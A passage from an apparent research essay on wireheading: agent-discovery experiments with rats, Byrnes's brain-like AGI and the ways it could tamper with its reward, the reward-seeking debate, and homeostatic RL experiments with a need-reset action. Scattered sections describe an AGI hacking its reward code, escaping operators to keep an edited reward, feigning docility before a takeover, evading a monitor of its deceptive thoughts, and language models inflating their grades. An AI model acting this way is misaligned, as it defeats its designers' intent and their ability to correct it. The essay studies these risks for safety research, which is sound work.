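- Every agent has at least one decision and one utility. Directed paths from an agent's decisions to its own utilities join all of them into a single group, and different agents don't share a utility.
- Agents choose optimally after every change to a mechanism, which means they must be able to find out about the change.
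- An agent never switches between two equally good rules without a reason.
- Only decisions have mechanisms that respond to other mechanisms for the sake of a later effect.
- Experimenters can make any variable depend on its causes in any way they like.

Under weaker conditions, the procedure will still find the real decisions, but it may also label other variables as decisions. If the first assumption fails because a robot and a person work towards the same utility, the procedure wrongly identifies them as one agent.

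### A rat with two levers

Kenton and colleagues don't apply the procedure to real animals, so the following is only an illustration of how it might work. A rat chooses between two levers. A lever can deliver food, which raises the rat's dopamine signal, or it can switch on an electrode, which raises the signal directly:

choice of lever → food → signal
choice of lever → signal (through the electrode)

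The experimenters want to know whether the rat's utility is the signal, the food or both. They keep each change in place long enough for the rat to learn about it.

| Change | If only the signal is a utility | If only food is a utility | If both are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food moves from the left lever to the right, with the electrode off | Rat follows the food | Rat follows the food | Rat follows the food |
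| Current moves from left to right, and both levers give the same food | Rat follows the current | No change | Rat follows the current |
| Food moves from left to right, with the signal held constant | No change | Rat follows the food | Rat follows the food |

Moving the food with the electrode off can't show whether the rat cares about the food or only the signal, because a rat that cared only about the signal would still need food to raise it. More generally, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) prove in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that if an agent's decision can affect a distant target only through some intermediate variable, the agent will look at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate variable as towards the target. The electrode is useful because it gives the rat a way to raise the signal without food.

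The evidence from varying the current is fairly good. Rats work hard for electric current, and for light that fires only their dopamine neurons, even when neither brings any food. So something the implant raises is a utility for them, at least in a diagram that contains only these variables. Whether food is also a utility depends on what happens when the signal is held constant, which is hard to test.

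### Experiments that come close

Psychologists often make a food worthless to an animal by letting the animal eat its fill or by making the animal ill after eating. Millard and colleagues used illness in their blocking test with slow dopamine stimulation. The rats responded more weakly to the cue, which suggested that they had been expecting a particular food.

This result can't show whether the rats cared about the food itself. The illness would presumably make the food trigger less dopamine, so a rat that wanted only the dopamine should lose interest in the food too.

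Experimenters also have no equally simple way to make electric current worthless to a rat. *Validation and extension of the reward-mountain model* notes that rats do not get full from an electrical reward, although Olds found that rats with electrodes further forward in the brain seemed to have had enough after a while.

Drugs that block dopamine come closer to holding the signal constant. At low doses, rats need stronger stimulation to keep pressing the lever, and at high doses they stop. But a rat might stop because it has lost the reward, its willingness to make an effort or its ability to learn.

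*Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage* describes a way to separate some of these explanations. Rats held down a lever to earn stimulation. The experimenters varied the strength of the stimulation and the hold time required, and recorded the share of time each rat spent working. When the reward was light that fired dopamine neurons, a drug that kept released dopamine active for longer changed both how strong the stimulation had to be and how long the rats would hold the lever for it. When the reward was electric current in the medial forebrain bundle, the same drug had changed only how long they would hold the lever.

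The study's explanation is that dopamine neurons and other fibres in the bundle are parallel routes that meet at some later stage, where the brain evaluates rewards. In earlier work by the same group, rats valued sugar and current together more than either alone, which supports a shared stage. If this is right, the rat's diagram is missing a variable for the overall worth of an outcome. Adding it could change dopamine's role in the diagram from a utility to a means of raising that worth.

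An even harder problem is that dopamine helps the rat learn. Suppose the experimenters hold dopamine constant and move the food, and the rat keeps pressing the old lever. The rat may not care about food for its own sake, or it may be unable to learn that the food has moved. The procedure requires an agent that can adapt to every change, but holding dopamine constant may impair the rat's ability to adapt.

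Interfering with dopamine can also create the appearance of a utility. Greenstreet and colleagues triggered dopamine in the tail of the striatum in mice, and the mice's choices adapted to what triggered it. The procedure would therefore mark that dopamine as a utility, although it had apparently trained a habit without being anything the mice wanted.

The dopamine signal's response to food shrinks as the rat learns to expect the food, which breaks another assumption. The signal's mechanism therefore depends on the mechanism for food, much as the predicted clicks depend on how people react to posts. A diagram that treats dopamine as a fixed readout of food would mislead for the same reason.

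### Which variables, and which boundary?

Even with perfect experiments, a modeller could learn only about the variables in the diagram. Kenton and colleagues show this with a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. If the diagram contains the blueprint, the thermometer and whether its readings are correct, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the utility. If the modeller leaves out whether the readings are correct, the thermometer becomes the utility, and if the modeller leaves out the blueprint instead, the thermometer becomes a decision.

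Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the point to agency in general. They argue that whether something is an agent depends on where we draw its boundary, which variables we include, and what we count as a goal and as adapting. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. Whether to include the thermometer's blueprint in a diagram depends on the question we are asking, and someone who wants to know what the designer was aiming at has a good reason to include the readings.

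MacDermott and colleagues object that *Discovering Agents* never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. One can draw the same causal model of a mouse and its cheese with or without mechanism variables, and the paper's procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them. This is a serious gap in the theory, but it matters less in a laboratory, where experimenters can tell whether a change lasts long enough for an animal to learn about it or affects only a single trial.

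The choice of boundary is harder to settle by experiment, because a program can behave identically under two different boundaries. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) gives an example in which two situations occur equally often, and the only available action brings a reward of 1 in one and 0 in the other. The learner can't tell the situations apart and expects 0.5 in both. If whatever blurs the situations together counts as part of the learner, the true values are 1 and 0, and the learner is wrong both times. If it counts as part of the environment, the learner faces only one situation, which is worth 0.5 on average, and its estimate is exactly right.

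If we draw the agent's boundary at the rat's skin, dopamine is inside the agent. If we draw it around the circuits that select actions, dopamine is an input from outside, much like the reward of a textbook reinforcement learning agent. The rat behaves the same either way, so watching it can't show where the boundary belongs. Definitions of wireheading that depend on such a boundary will need another basis for placing it.

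### What behaviour leaves open

A more basic problem is that the same behaviour can fit more than one reward, even when everyone agrees on the variables and the boundary. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, since the agent then has no reason to prefer one action to another. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh later showed that watching an agent in enough different environments can remove much of this ambiguity if the agent always acts optimally.

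Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider what happens without that proviso. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. Any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for current might want the current and plan well. It might also want nothing and have a planner that always makes it press, or hate the current and have a planner that always picks the worst option. All three rats would press the lever equally often in every experiment.

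Armstrong and Mindermann argue that favouring simple explanations doesn't rule out the odd ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward. A planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward, paired with a reward of zero, has about the shortest possible description. Reversing both the planner and the reward of a sensible explanation adds almost nothing to its length. So an observer needs assumptions about what counts as rational, and can't get them from behaviour alone.

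The procedure in *Discovering Agents* avoids this problem by assuming that agents choose optimally. That assumption is least safe in the cases that matter most for wireheading. Heath's patient with epilepsy pressed a button that gave him irritating stimulation, but only because he was trying to recall a memory. If the stimulation had been moved to another button and he had switched to pressing that one, the procedure would have marked the stimulation as his utility.

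### Degrees of goal-directedness

The procedure gives only a yes or no, and animals often fall in between. The rats that largely lost interest in slow dopamine stimulation when it took five or ten lever presses to get it still poked their noses into a port many times when every poke earned it. Whether their behaviour followed the stimulation depended on how many responses it required.

MacDermott and colleagues instead propose a graded measure: how much better one can predict an agent's choices by supposing that it pursues a goal, with whatever level of skill fits best, than by supposing that it chooses at random. For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best goal-based prediction gives its choices an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for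 a choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, because the measure depends on how strongly the mouse's choices are linked to the cheese, whether it seeks the cheese or avoids it.

This measure doesn't require anyone to label mechanisms, but it depends on the choice of variables. If the "goal" can be the agent's own actions, any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score. The score can also change when the agent moves to unfamiliar conditions, which is a drawback for studying rats that have just received an electrode.

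An agent's score also depends on how finely its goal is described. In one of the paper's simulations, an agent had to reach a goal area that grew from one square to several. The score for this goal fell as the area grew, because reaching a larger area was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. When a program searched for the goal that best fitted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest squares.

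Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) make this a general objection in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, its protein or an end to hunger. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that we can measure only how well a formal model fits a system. Experiments can still rule out many of these goals, for instance by replacing the cheese with something else that relieves hunger. But a finer distinction can always be drawn, and one of the hardest to test is between food and the signal it produces.

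Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined the agent's internal representations as well as its behaviour. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the experimenters removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.

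Removing the door cuts off the key's effects, much as the procedure in *Discovering Agents* requires. A strict reading would count the key as a weak utility, but it was more likely a distraction, since the prompt explained what keys do. Arghal and colleagues also decoded a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. Such evidence can help distinguish a mistaken belief from an unexpected goal. Recordings from a rat's brain might do the same, though someone would still have to decide which activity represents a belief and which represents a reward.

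### From a utility to tampering

Suppose that all these difficulties disappeared, and experiments showed that the dopamine signal was the rat's only utility. A rat that pressed for current would then be pursuing exactly what it optimises. The diagram would show two routes to the signal, one through food and one through the electrode, and the experiments would give no reason to call either improper. Calling the use of the electrode tampering requires the further assumption that the signal was supposed to track food, based on either evolution or the animal's other desires.

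If food turned out to be a utility too, a rat that starved at the lever would be trading one thing it wanted for another. People do this whenever they choose between two goods, and we don't call it tampering unless one good was supposed to serve the other.

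## Where can wireheading enter an AGI built from a learning and a steering subsystem?

Engineers who build an AGI will have written the code that computes its reward, so they won't need electrodes and levers to find it. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has studied how such a machine might still wirehead. His online series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, revised in January 2026, describes an AGI that learns and makes decisions in the same basic way as a human brain. Nobody has built one yet. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Byrnes guesses that a superintelligent one will arrive in 5 to 25 years, though he says it could be sooner or later.

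### Two subsystems

In *Two subsystems* (2026), Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. He assigns more than 90% of the brain's volume to the learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala. Its output is useless at first and improves with experience. The steering subsystem is the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and evolution specified most of its circuits in advance. One of these circuits makes a mouse run away when a dark shape expands overhead, since the shape may be a bird of prey. Others compute rewards, such as the reward for eating when hungry. In an AGI, programmers would write the steering subsystem.

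The steering subsystem has simple senses of its own but no abstract concepts. It can detect sugar on the tongue, but nothing in it represents a bakery, so it is hard to see how it could reward a plan to visit one.

Byrnes's answer is a set of learned predictors called thought assessors. The learning subsystem contains a world-model and a thought generator, which uses the model to produce one thought at a time. For Byrnes, a thought can be a plan, a memory or what someone is looking at. Hundreds or thousands of thought assessors each predict one thing that the steering subsystem can use, such as a sweet taste, pain or crying. One predicts the thought's valence, meaning how good or bad it is overall, and serves as the value function. The steering subsystem combines the predictions with its own information about the body and sets the actual valence. If the valence is high, the thought persists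 and can control behaviour. If it is low, the thought generator replaces the thought.

### A plan to eat cake

Byrnes illustrates the process with prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake. The first time someone eats it, the sweetness triggers an innate reward that the thought assessors did not predict, so the assessors change. Byrnes calls this change credit assignment, and its basic rule is that the thought that is active when the reward arrives gets the credit. The person is thinking about eating prinsesstårta, so that concept becomes linked to sweetness and to positive valence.

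Some weeks later, the person is hungry and thinks of ordering one. Suppose the steering subsystem uses a very simple formula:

valence = appetite × predicted food − predicted effort

If the predicted food is 0.9, the predicted effort is 0.2 and the appetite is 1, the plan scores 0.7 and beats staying on the sofa, which scores 0.1. If the person feels sick, the appetite might fall to −1, and the same plan would immediately score −1.1, although the person has learned nothing new about cake. Byrnes would like to steer an AGI in this way, by changing the weights in the formula while the AGI is running.

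The thought assessors score the plan when the person thinks of it, using whatever they have learned by then. The design therefore resembles the agents that judge the future by their current reward function, except that it uses a learned estimate that keeps changing.

### Three ways to interfere

The most obvious target is the steering subsystem's code. An AGI that can write to its own memory could replace the valence with the largest number the memory can hold, or raise the appetite weight from 1 to 1,000. This is the eighth test case, and it easily fits Everitt and colleagues' definition of reward tampering, because the programmers can say which code is the reward function and who is supposed to change it.

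The AGI could instead edit the assessor that predicts valence, so that some useless plan scores highly. In a textbook agent, an inflated estimate soon shrinks, because the reward that corrects it comes from a separate source. The correction is less dependable in Byrnes's design, because the steering subsystem sends the assessor's guess back as the right answer unless something triggers an override, such as pain or a prediction from another assessor. An AGI that edited this assessor would therefore also raise the signal that trains the assessor, until an override occurred. The working definition of wireheading covers this edit, although it doesn't cover an overwritten value estimate in a textbook agent.

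This happens because the reward is partly made of learned predictions. Byrnes's earlier post *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021) gives the example of someone thinking of eating a salty cracker. The body signals directly to the hypothalamus that salt is low, but the hypothalamus relies on a learned prediction that the cracker will supply some. The reward for the thought is therefore only partly grounded in the state of the body.

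The third target is credit assignment. Credit goes to whatever thought is active, so it can go to the wrong one. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett once felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and thought she had found love, but she was coming down with flu. An agent that understood how credit is assigned could cause such mistakes on purpose, by choosing what to think about when a reward was due. Byrnes compares this to crying on command. He can't do it directly, but he can bring on a few tears by imagining kittens shivering in cold rain. He thinks a person who hates something can probably learn to like it in a similarly indirect way.

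An AGI might use this method to change its own values. *The technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2026) describes an AGI that values obeying the law but would prefer not to have that value. If it couldn't hack into its own code, it might still direct its thoughts so that credit assignment gradually weakened its respect for the law. The working definition would not count this as wireheading, because the AGI would not have to raise its reward. The definition would also exclude an AGI that shut down credit assignment altogether to protect its present goals. Byrnes thinks this is likely too, unless the AGI approves of being corrected.

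Interference can also be unplanned. Learning favours thoughts with high valence, including those that score highly because an assessor has made a mistake. Byrnes suspects that this is why the thought generator did not evolve direct control over credit assignment. The world-model also limits the problem. A person can imagine a cat on an empty desk but can't think that they are seeing one, and imagining a meal doesn't stop the hypothalamus from registering hunger.

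### Weak and strong wireheading drives

An agent with a weak wireheading drive wants a higher reward signal, other things being equal, while an agent with a strong one would do anything to get it. Byrnes roughly equates the drive in humans with the desire to feel good. He thinks almost everyone has the weak version and almost nobody has the strong one.

He expects the same of a brain-like AGI. An agent wants reward itself only if it has a concept of reward and credit assignment has attached value to that concept. A self-aware AGI will sometimes be thinking about its reward when a reward arrives, so the concept will probably gain some value. But it will also get rewards while thinking about other things, and those will gain value too. Byrnes calls avoiding a strong wireheading drive "trivial and automatic", because credit assignment only needs to have attached positive value to something other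 than reward at least once. He thinks avoiding even a weak drive is much harder.

Two features of credit assignment should help keep the drive weak. First, if most of the credit goes to thoughts that come slightly before an unexpected reward, the reward signal itself arrives too late to get much. Second, once something predicts a reward well, later predictors tend to gain little value, much as an established cue blocks a redundant one in a rat. For example, a child learns that eating candy predicts a reward, and later learns that certain signals in the brain predict the same reward. The candy already predicts it, so there is no prediction error and the idea of brain signals gains no value. Designers could also try to find the concept of reward in the world-model and fix its value at neutral, though this would require much better tools for reading a world-model.

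Ruling out a strong drive is only partly reassuring, because there is a wide gap between the two definitions. An AGI that valued its reward signal a thousand times more than anything else would still care about other things, so it would not have a strong drive, but it might behave almost as if it did. The woman who used her thalamic stimulator all day presumably still loved her family, but she neglected them. Byrnes's argument gives good reason to expect an AGI to have some competing desires, but it doesn't show that they will be strong enough to restrain its pursuit of reward.

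### Knowing about cocaine

Byrnes uses himself to illustrate the difference between knowing about a reward and wanting it. He has never taken cocaine. He is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, but when he imagines taking it he feels nothing much either way. His world-model predicts the effect correctly, but his thought assessors, which determine how appealing the plan is, have barely responded to what he has read and heard. They would respond strongly to the drug itself, which is why people become addicted to cocaine by taking it rather than by reading about it.

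An AGI could understand that editing its reward code would produce an enormous reward but still not want to do it. It might even avoid the edit, as people avoid cocaine because they foresee what it would do to their desires.

In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*, Byrnes applies the same reasoning to self-deception. If you care about the moon and a villain is threatening to blow it up, you would not respond by making yourself believe that "the moon" is a paper circle taped to your ceiling, because by your present values that would do nothing for the moon. A reader objected that people deceive themselves all the time. They do, but they rarely plan to, so the objection is stronger against the claim that an AGI would never deceive itself than against the claim that it would not choose to.

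A bigger difficulty is that the agent in Byrnes's 2021 post can revise its values by imagination. It has a learned model of its immediate rewards as well as a value function, and when the two disagree about an imagined plan, it may change one to match the other. If the reward model had correctly generalised to hacking, the agent might start to want to hack its reward after merely thinking it through, although Byrnes thinks only real rewards can systematically shift what such an agent wants. Whether the agent could know that hacking is rewarding without wanting to do it would then depend on how the programmers had connected the two models, and the human experience of cocaine would be a poor guide.

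### Why a wireheading AGI might not sit idle

Byrnes argues that a wireheading AGI could be dangerous even if it would end up as harmless as a person in an opium haze, because it would have to make plans before it reached that state. If it expected its operators to notice the edited reward code and restore the original, it would have a reason to escape their control first. People addicted to drugs also scheme to get more of them, and an AGI might be far better at it.

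Astral Codex Ten's *Practically a Book Review* describes a similar scenario with a chess program. While the program is weak, its best way to get reward is to play chess well, so someone watching it would see only good chess. Once it is powerful enough, its best way is to kill all humans and then alter its own reward without interference.

Both stories assume that the AGI cares about its reward over a long future. An AGI that wanted only the highest signal in the next second would have no reason to guard its power supply for the next century. A weak drive also has to compete with the AGI's other desires, which might include a desire not to hurt anyone. Byrnes hopes that making such an AGI cautious about drastic actions could help prevent a catastrophe.

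### The prediction dilemma

Byrnes divides the task of giving an AGI the right motivations into two parts. Outer alignment means the reward code gives high rewards when the AGI does what its designers intended. Inner alignment means the thought assessors correctly predict the rewards a plan will bring. It would seem that designers should want as much of both as possible.

But suppose designing a better solar cell would bring a reward of 5, and hacking into the steering subsystem would bring 1,000. Thought assessors that predicted reward perfectly would give the hack a score of 1,000, and the AGI would carry it out. If the assessors gave it a score of 0, the AGI would keep working on the solar cell, but its assessors would be wrong by 1,000, which is inner misalignment by definition.

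The useful mistake is also fragile. It persists because the AGI never tries the hack and so never gets the reward that would correct it. One successful hack, even an accidental one, could teach the AGI how rewarding the hack is, just as a first dose of cocaine can teach a person how rewarding the drug is.

Designers can't just stop the AGI from learning, because its thought assessors start out random and it needs rewards to acquire any sensible goals. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) presents this as a general problem that includes hacking the code as one case. Learning tends to fit an AGI's motivations too closely to its reward function, including its errors. For example, if human feedback is part of the reward, the AGI may learn to force people to give it good feedback. With too little learning, its motivations may have little to do with what anyone intended.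 There may be no safe amount in between, since an AGI can have crude motivations about some things and exploit the reward function's errors about others.

There are other drawbacks when an AI's values match its reward less closely. A commenter on *Reward function design* (Byrnes, 2025) points out that one proposed method for making an AI accept shutdown works only if the AI optimises its reward.

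Byrnes judges each update by the designers' intentions instead of by how much it improves reward predictions. An update that makes the thought "I will secretly hack into my own Steering Subsystem" more appealing makes those predictions more accurate, but it takes the AGI further from what its designers wanted. He therefore considers it a bad update that designers need to find a way to prevent.

This resolves the contradiction, but it doesn't give designers a method. They would need to recognise bad updates as the AGI learned, which requires a way to tell what a thought is about. The screening learner that Opryshko and colleagues built does part of this automatically, but it also protects mistaken values.

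This solution also requires a designer. When a heroin user's brain learns how rewarding heroin is, its reward prediction gets more accurate. To call that a bad update, we need another standard, such as evolution or what the person wants on reflection.

### When thoughts earn reward

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on what the agent does and what happens in the world, as almost every reward function in reinforcement learning does. Under such a function, a penalty for lying is hard to distinguish from a penalty for getting caught, so an AGI could learn only to avoid getting caught. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he predicts that these reward functions will eventually produce AI that pretends to be docile while it looks for opportunities to take over.

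Byrnes therefore wants an AGI's reward to depend on its thoughts as well. The reward for thinking of a salty cracker already works this way, and he believes human social instincts do too. In an AGI, a separate system might adjust the reward based on the thought generator's activity.

Definitions of tampering work poorly here. Thinking is arguably an action on one's own parts, so under Majha and colleagues' definition, someone who planned to eat a cracker because they lacked salt would be wireheading. That can't be right, because the reward for the plan motivates the person to eat the cracker.

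A better question is whether the thought still indicates what the reward relies on it to indicate. A plan to eat salt earns reward because such plans usually lead to salt. An agent that learned to hold the plan in mind without acting on it would get the reward without the salt, at least until its thought assessors learned that the plan no longer led to salt. Similarly, an AGI that lost reward for deceptive thoughts might learn to plan deceptions in terms the monitoring system didn't recognise. The AGI would have left the reward code alone but changed how its thoughts relate to the information the code receives. This is close to what Everitt and colleagues call tampering with the input. Byrnes accepts that many plans for rewarding thoughts will fail, though he considers the approach the only hope for brain-like AGI.

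Curiosity is another reward that depends on what an agent thinks, and Byrnes expects an AGI to need it early in training. He worries that a curious AGI might spend eternity mentally running Rule 110, a simple program that generates endlessly complicated patterns. The AGI would be discovering real patterns and its reward function would be working as written, so this is gaming rather than wireheading. Like a wirehead, though, the AGI would get its reward without paying attention to the outside world.

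### Do agents learn to seek reward?

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that, contrary to a common assumption, reward shapes an agent's thinking but need not become its goal. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, which are mostly about trash. If the robot later becomes clever enough to realise that it could press the button itself, Turner questions why it would. Pressing the button would make the robot more likely to press it again, but nothing in its training has made it care about that.

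This is close to Byrnes's account of credit assignment, though Byrnes more readily expects some desire for reward to develop. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne reached a much more pessimistic conclusion the same year, in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*. They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits equally well with the hypothesis that its reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that its reward is whatever number the camera sees. The agent can test this by putting paper with a 1 written on it in front of the camera. If the reward becomes 1, the agent has learned how to get the maximum reward without improving the world.

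Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably run this test, and would then use all the resources it could get to keep its reward high and to stop people from interfering. They expect this to be catastrophic. Their argument assumes, among other things, that the agent plans rationally, that it loses little by running the test, that it has no strong bias towards the hypothesis its designers prefer, and that it can beat humans in a conflict.

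The two arguments concern different agents. The agent with the camera chooses whatever its best hypothesis predicts will bring the most reward, so once it believes that the paper works, it wants to use it. Turner's robot and Byrnes's AGI could believe the same thing without wanting to use the paper. But a brain-like AGI might come to want this through experience. If curiosity led it to hold up the paper once, it would receive the reward while thinking about the paper, and credit assignment would make the idea more appealing. Byrnes thinks an AGI needs curiosity, which makes such an experiment more likely.

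Which argument applies to a real system depends largely on how closely its values come to match its rewards. *Self-dialogue* (Byrnes, 2025) is a debate between Byrnes's optimistic and pessimistic sides. The pessimist expects a brain-like AGI to end up either wanting reward itself or wanting to force people to give it reward. Byrnes thus takes strong reward-seeking more seriously in this later work than the phrase "trivial and automatic" suggests.

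Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers it plausible that training would favour an agent that seeks reward, because reward-seeking is a simple goal that needs no unnecessary reasoning. The argument draws on Redwood's behavioural selection model, in which training favours a pattern of thought to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected. Wanting to put trash in bins would do well if every task involved trash, but a general habit of working out what is rewarded and doing it would have an advantage if the tasks varied.

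*Physics of RL* finds this effect in a mathematical model. Reward-seeking can start as a very unlikely way to think and still become dominant if training is diverse enough. In the model, each tenfold fall in its starting probability requires diversity to increase by roughly the same factor. This supports Turner's view for narrow training but weakens it for an AGI that learns from thousands of different tasks. The model is simple, though, and has no thought assessors or steering subsystem.

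Africa and Ting prove that in some formal settings controlling the reward channel always yields more reward than doing the task. Their language models inflated their own grades, which shows that training can reinforce tampering when tampering is easy, but not that the models wanted reward.

### Does the brain divide this way?

The case for a weak wireheading drive relies heavily on the example of humans, so it matters whether Byrnes is right about the brain. He treats his account as a set of hypotheses, not as neuroscience consensus. His division of the brain into learning and steering subsystems also resembles the discredited triune brain theory, in which evolution stacked a mammalian brain and then a neocortex on top of a reptilian one. Byrnes agrees that this theory is wrong. The earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three supposed layers, and he thinks the learning and steering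 subsystems developed side by side from the start.

The claim that the cortex learns from scratch is more contested. According to Byrnes, the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly accepts it, but the psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby would strongly disagree, because they hold that evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules. Joshua Tenenbaum, who builds computational models of thought, would probably object too. If the critics are right, the learning subsystem may contain some innate goals. A programmer who copied such a brain could not put all of its reward into one readable piece of code, and the resulting AGI could tamper with its reward in more places.

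In a related proposal, *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016), Adam Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording suggested that the brain optimises many cost functions, which differ between areas and change as an animal develops. Marblestone has since supported Byrnes's division in an interview, arguing that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many specialised cell types, as one would expect if evolution had specified their circuits individually, whereas the cortex largely repeats the same few. But if different areas have different cost functions, an agent could corrupt the training of one area while the others went on learning normally. Any distributed reward raises the same question of whether corrupting one part counts as wireheading.

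*Social agency* (2026) objects to the cake example. It argues that when Byrnes gets hungry and thinks of ordering a cake, he is following an association he learned from other people, not working out a plan from his world-model. If people seldom search widely for ways to get what they want, that may partly explain why they seldom wirehead. An AGI that did plan from its world-model would then be more likely than a human to think of hacking its reward.

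O'Reilly and his colleagues see more value in the comparison with people. In *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* (2017), they argue that human behaviour and brain mechanisms are a useful guide to an AGI copied from the brain, and they reject the claim that such an AGI is inherently more dangerous than other kinds. But in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (2018), the same group warns that an AGI that keeps learning may change its goals. In an example from Byrnes, an AGI told to do what a person wants might at first treat the person as having one consistent set of wishes. If it later learned that people's wishes conflict and depend on the situation, its goal would no longer clearly refer to anything, and its behaviour could change a great deal even if no one had changed its reward.

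## Can an agent wirehead if its reward is an internal need, or if it has no reward?

In Byrnes's AGI, the programmers would know where the reward is. Other designs fit the usual definitions of wireheading less well. In some, the agent has needs, such as hunger, and gets reward only for relieving them, which limits how much it can gain by tampering. In others, the agent has no reward and instead pursues a goal or tries to make its observations match its expectations.

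### Reward as relief

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give the standard definition of homeostatic reward. Each bodily variable, such as temperature or blood sugar, has a setpoint, which is its ideal level. The drive, D, measures how far the variables are from their setpoints. The reward for an action is the drive before it minus the drive after it:

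r_t = D_t − D_(t+1)

If an animal's drive falls from 10 to 7 when it eats, it gets a reward of 3. If its drive then climbs back to 10 as it digests the meal, it gets a total of −3. Over an episode of T steps, nearly everything cancels:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_(T−1) − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

The drive can't be negative, so the total reward can't exceed D₀, the drive at the start. An animal can't increase its total reward by getting hungry and eating over and over, because getting hungry subtracts as much as eating adds.

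A discount factor γ below 1 doesn't remove the limit. The total becomes

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γ^(T−2)D_(T−1)) − γ^(T−1)D_T

and every term after D₀ is subtracted. Keramati and Gutkin use a similar equation to prove that an animal that maximises its discounted reward also minimises its discounted deviations from the setpoint. Without discounting, a long period of starvation would make no difference to the total as long as the animal was well fed at the end.

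This limit seems to protect well against wireheading. The tampering tile in Majha and colleagues' grid gave more reward than any legitimate task could. But an agent that took control of its own needs could never get more total reward than D₀.

### An agent that can reset its needs

In November 2026, Metoyer tested whether the limit protects a learner. The agent's needs are to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Its drive starts at 0.75, and the needs grow a little at every step. In the main task, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal earns a reward of nearly 1 if the agent is quick and much less if it is slow.

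The agent has seven actions, one of which normally does nothing. In some runs, Metoyer made that action reset all three needs to zero. Each run trained a new agent for two million steps with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. A run counted as solving the task if the agent's average success rate over the last tenth of training was at least 90%.

The agent solved the task in 2 of 80 runs with the reset action and in 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, where it had to fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball, it succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the reset action and in all 20 without it.

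The agents neglected the task even though completing it would have earned them more reward. An episode that fails the task earns at most 0.75, whatever the agent does with its needs. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the main task and found that an agent could earn at least 1.46 on every one by resetting its needs once or twice and then reaching the goal. The trained agents earned about 0.7. In a simplified version of the grid, the ideal agent gained only 0.01 to 0.05 from being able to reset its needs. The best policy therefore tampers a little and still does the task, and the agents failed to learn it.

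The agents' final behaviour was close to random. The typical agent scored between 1.84 and 1.94, depending on the setting, on a measure of randomness with a maximum of 1.95. The agents picked up the key in 73% to 92% of episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%. They didn't press the reset button especially often, pressing it on 6% to 27% of steps, compared with 14% for a random agent.

Metoyer suggests an explanation but hasn't tested it. An agent that acts at random hits the reset button about 91 times in a full-length episode, which is enough to keep its needs low and earn most of the 0.75. It has little more to gain by reducing its needs further, and the rare reward for reaching the goal may get lost among the many small rewards for relief.

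"Wireheading" is therefore a loose description of what Metoyer's agents did. They kept their reward from relief near its limit without doing the task, which satisfies the working definition. But they never learned to go straight for anything, unlike the rats that starved in Rossi and Stutz's experiment, which went straight for the lever that delivered current.

### A price on tampering

Metoyer also charged the agent for each reset. These results are for one setting of the main task, with 20 runs in each condition:

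| What the agent was trained on | Runs that solved the task |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 |
| Task reward and needs, no reset action | 20 |
| Task reward and needs, free resets | 1 |
| Same, at 0.01 per reset | 3 |
| Same, at 0.1 per reset | 20 |
| Same, at 1 per reset | 20 |

The needs helped the agent learn when it couldn't reset them, but did more harm than good when it could reset them without a penalty. A penalty of 0.1 for resetting solved the problem, although the agent learned more slowly than it did with no reset action.

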